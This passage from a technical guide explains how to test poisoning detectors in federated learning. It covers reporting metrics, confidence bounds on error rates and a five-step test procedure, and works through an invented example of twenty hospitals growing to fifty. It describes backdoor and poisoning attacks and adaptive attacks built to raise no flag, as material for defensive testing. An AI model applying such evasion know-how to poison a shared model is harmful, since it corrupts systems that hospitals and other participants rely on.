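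### What to report

A useful test report gives counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see how much evidence there is.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| True and false positive rates | Calculate each separately for updates and for rounds |
| Detection delay | Rounds from the first poisoned update to the first correct flag |
| Model accuracy | Correct answers on clean test data, overall and for each class and client |
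| Backdoor success | Share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer |
| Honest clients excluded | Share excluded in each group of clients |

A single score that combines several measures can be the same for two detectors that an operator would respond to very differently. Han and colleagues rate CustodianFL's cosine check by dividing the number of correct flags by the sum of correct flags, false flags and all malicious updates, so the best possible score is ½. If there are 100 malicious updates, a detector that catches 50 with no false flags scores 50/150, or ⅓. One that catches all 100 but also flags 100 honest updates scores 100/300, also ⅓.

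Detection delay should be reported with the share of attacks that the detector never caught. Otherwise, a detector that catches half of all attacks within two rounds and misses the rest appears to have a delay of two rounds. Backdoor success should be compared with the rate for an unattacked model, which sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

A test should report excluded clients by group because false flags rarely fall evenly across groups. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a server may mistake a long tail of unusual users for noisy updates. If those users are 2% of clients and the server excludes all of them, the overall false positive rate is only 2%.

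### How many trials a claim needs

A detector with no errors in a test may still make errors later. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 clean rounds, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is therefore about 1%. Its miss rate could still be as high as 18% if it was tested on only 15 injected attacks and caught them all. The table shows how many trials are needed to support a given claim with 95% confidence.

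| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The trials have to be independent, and rounds from the same training run usually aren't. Suppose 300 clean rounds come from ten runs of 30 rounds, and false alarms come in bursts that affect only some runs. Ten runs without a false alarm then show only that fewer than 26% of runs have one. Updates within a round can also depend on each other. In one test, CustodianFL caught all 400 malicious submissions in 100 rounds, but the four attackers in each round behaved alike. It is therefore more realistic to count 100 trials, which puts the miss rate below 3%, than 400, which would put it below 0.8%. Even the 3% bound assumes that the rounds are independent.

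Each attack needs its own trials, so showing a miss rate below 5% for five attacks at three strengths takes at least 885 runs. Testing on live rounds can also take too long. A phone network that completes a round every 2.4 minutes gets through 300 in 12 hours, but hospitals that train once a night need ten months. Hospitals therefore have to get most of their evidence from simulations or, if their privacy rules allow storage, from replaying stored updates.

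### A test procedure

The team should run the following tests on a separate copy of the system, so that they don't affect the live model. It should choose the threshold on one set of runs and measure the error rates on another, because using the same runs for both tends to make a method look better than it is. BaFFLe's look-back window, for example, was chosen from the same results that were used to show how well BaFFLe worked.

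1. **Run clean training.** Use many runs with different random starting points and selections of clients. Include ordinary disruptions such as dropouts and software updates, and count every flag as false.
2. **Inject faults.** Change days to hours in one hospital's records, repeat one sensor reading for a week, send an outdated model, and put "not a number" into one entry. Record these results separately from the attacks.
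3. **Run known attacks at several strengths.** Include random noise, reversed signs, flipped labels, model replacement, and at least one attack that stays within the honest range. For each, vary the size of the updates and the number of attackers, and go low enough to find where detection fails.
4. **Run adaptive attacks.** Give a colleague the detector's code, its threshold and everything a real client can see. Ask for the most harmful attack that raises no flag. The result to report is the damage, since such an attack has a detection rate of zero by design.
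5. **Practise the full response.** Start an attack without telling the operators when. Measure how long they take to pause training, find a clean checkpoint, get approval and restart, and how much damage is left in the restored model. Repeat the exercise with a false alarm, and with a list of suspects that wrongly includes an honest client.

The team should repeat all five at each size the system is due to reach, and whenever a new kind of client joins. At each size, it should also record the detector's running time, which can rise steeply for methods that compare every pair of clients. In FLPoison's timing test, a detector called DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging.

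Before a new threshold takes effect, it should run silently beside the old one. In every live round, the server calculates both decisions but acts only on the old threshold, and the team investigates each case where the decisions differ. The silent run shows how many false alarms the new threshold would raise on real data. It gives little information about missed attacks, because the team doesn't know which live updates, if any, are poisoned. Under secure aggregation, the server can make this comparison only for checks on the combined model, unless clients test both thresholds themselves.

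### Twenty hospitals become fifty

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty general hospitals train a model once a night, and the server flags any update that is too far from the median of that night's updates. It sets the limit from the median absolute deviation. Then 24 more general hospitals and six children's hospitals join.

The team simulates 300 independent clean rounds before and after the expansion. It also injects 60 attacks from one general hospital and, after the expansion, 60 from one children's hospital. An attack counts as detected if the server flags the attacker within 20 rounds. The last column shows a new rule that gives each kind of hospital its own baseline.

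| Measure | 20 hospitals, old rule | 50 hospitals, old rule | 50 hospitals, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates flagged, general hospitals | 12 of 6,000 (0.2%) | 13 of 13,200 (0.1%) | 26 of 13,200 (0.2%) |
| Honest updates flagged, children's hospitals | None present | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 18 of 1,800 (1%) |
| Clean rounds with a false flag | 12 of 300 (4%) | 266 of 300 (89%) | 41 of 300 (14%) |
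| Attacks detected, general hospital | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Attacks detected, children's hospital | None present | 60 of 60 (100%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Median detection delay, general hospital | 4 rounds | 7 rounds | 4 rounds |

After the expansion, the old rule falsely flags 553 of 15,000 updates, a false positive rate of 3.7%. Nearly all of these false flags fall on six hospitals, which the overall rate does not show. The more varied updates also widen the limit, so the server now misses one in five attacks from general hospitals.

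The old rule's perfect score against a hostile children's hospital is misleading, because it catches the attacker only by flagging every children's hospital sooner or later. If it flags 30% of honest updates from such hospitals, independently each night, an honest one has a more than 99.9% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 rounds. Under the new rule, that chance is only 18%. The new rule detects fewer of these attacks, but its flags are useful evidence of one.

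With the new rule, the server would still raise a false flag about once a week. The team therefore decides that a single flag will remove one update but won't pause training. In the practice exercise, one attack went unnoticed for 18 rounds, but the server kept only the last 15 nightly checkpoints, so no clean copy was left. The team extends storage to 60 nights and repeats the exercise.

The new rule then runs silently for 60 nights and raises flags on nine of them, or 15%, close to the simulated rate. False alarms may become less frequent after the switch, because the old rule was still excluding many of the children's hospitals' updates during the trial, so the model learned little from them and their updates stayed large. The team switches to the new rule but also clips the children's hospitals' updates, because the rule would still miss about a third of the attacks from that group. The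 team schedules the next full test for when another children's hospital joins.
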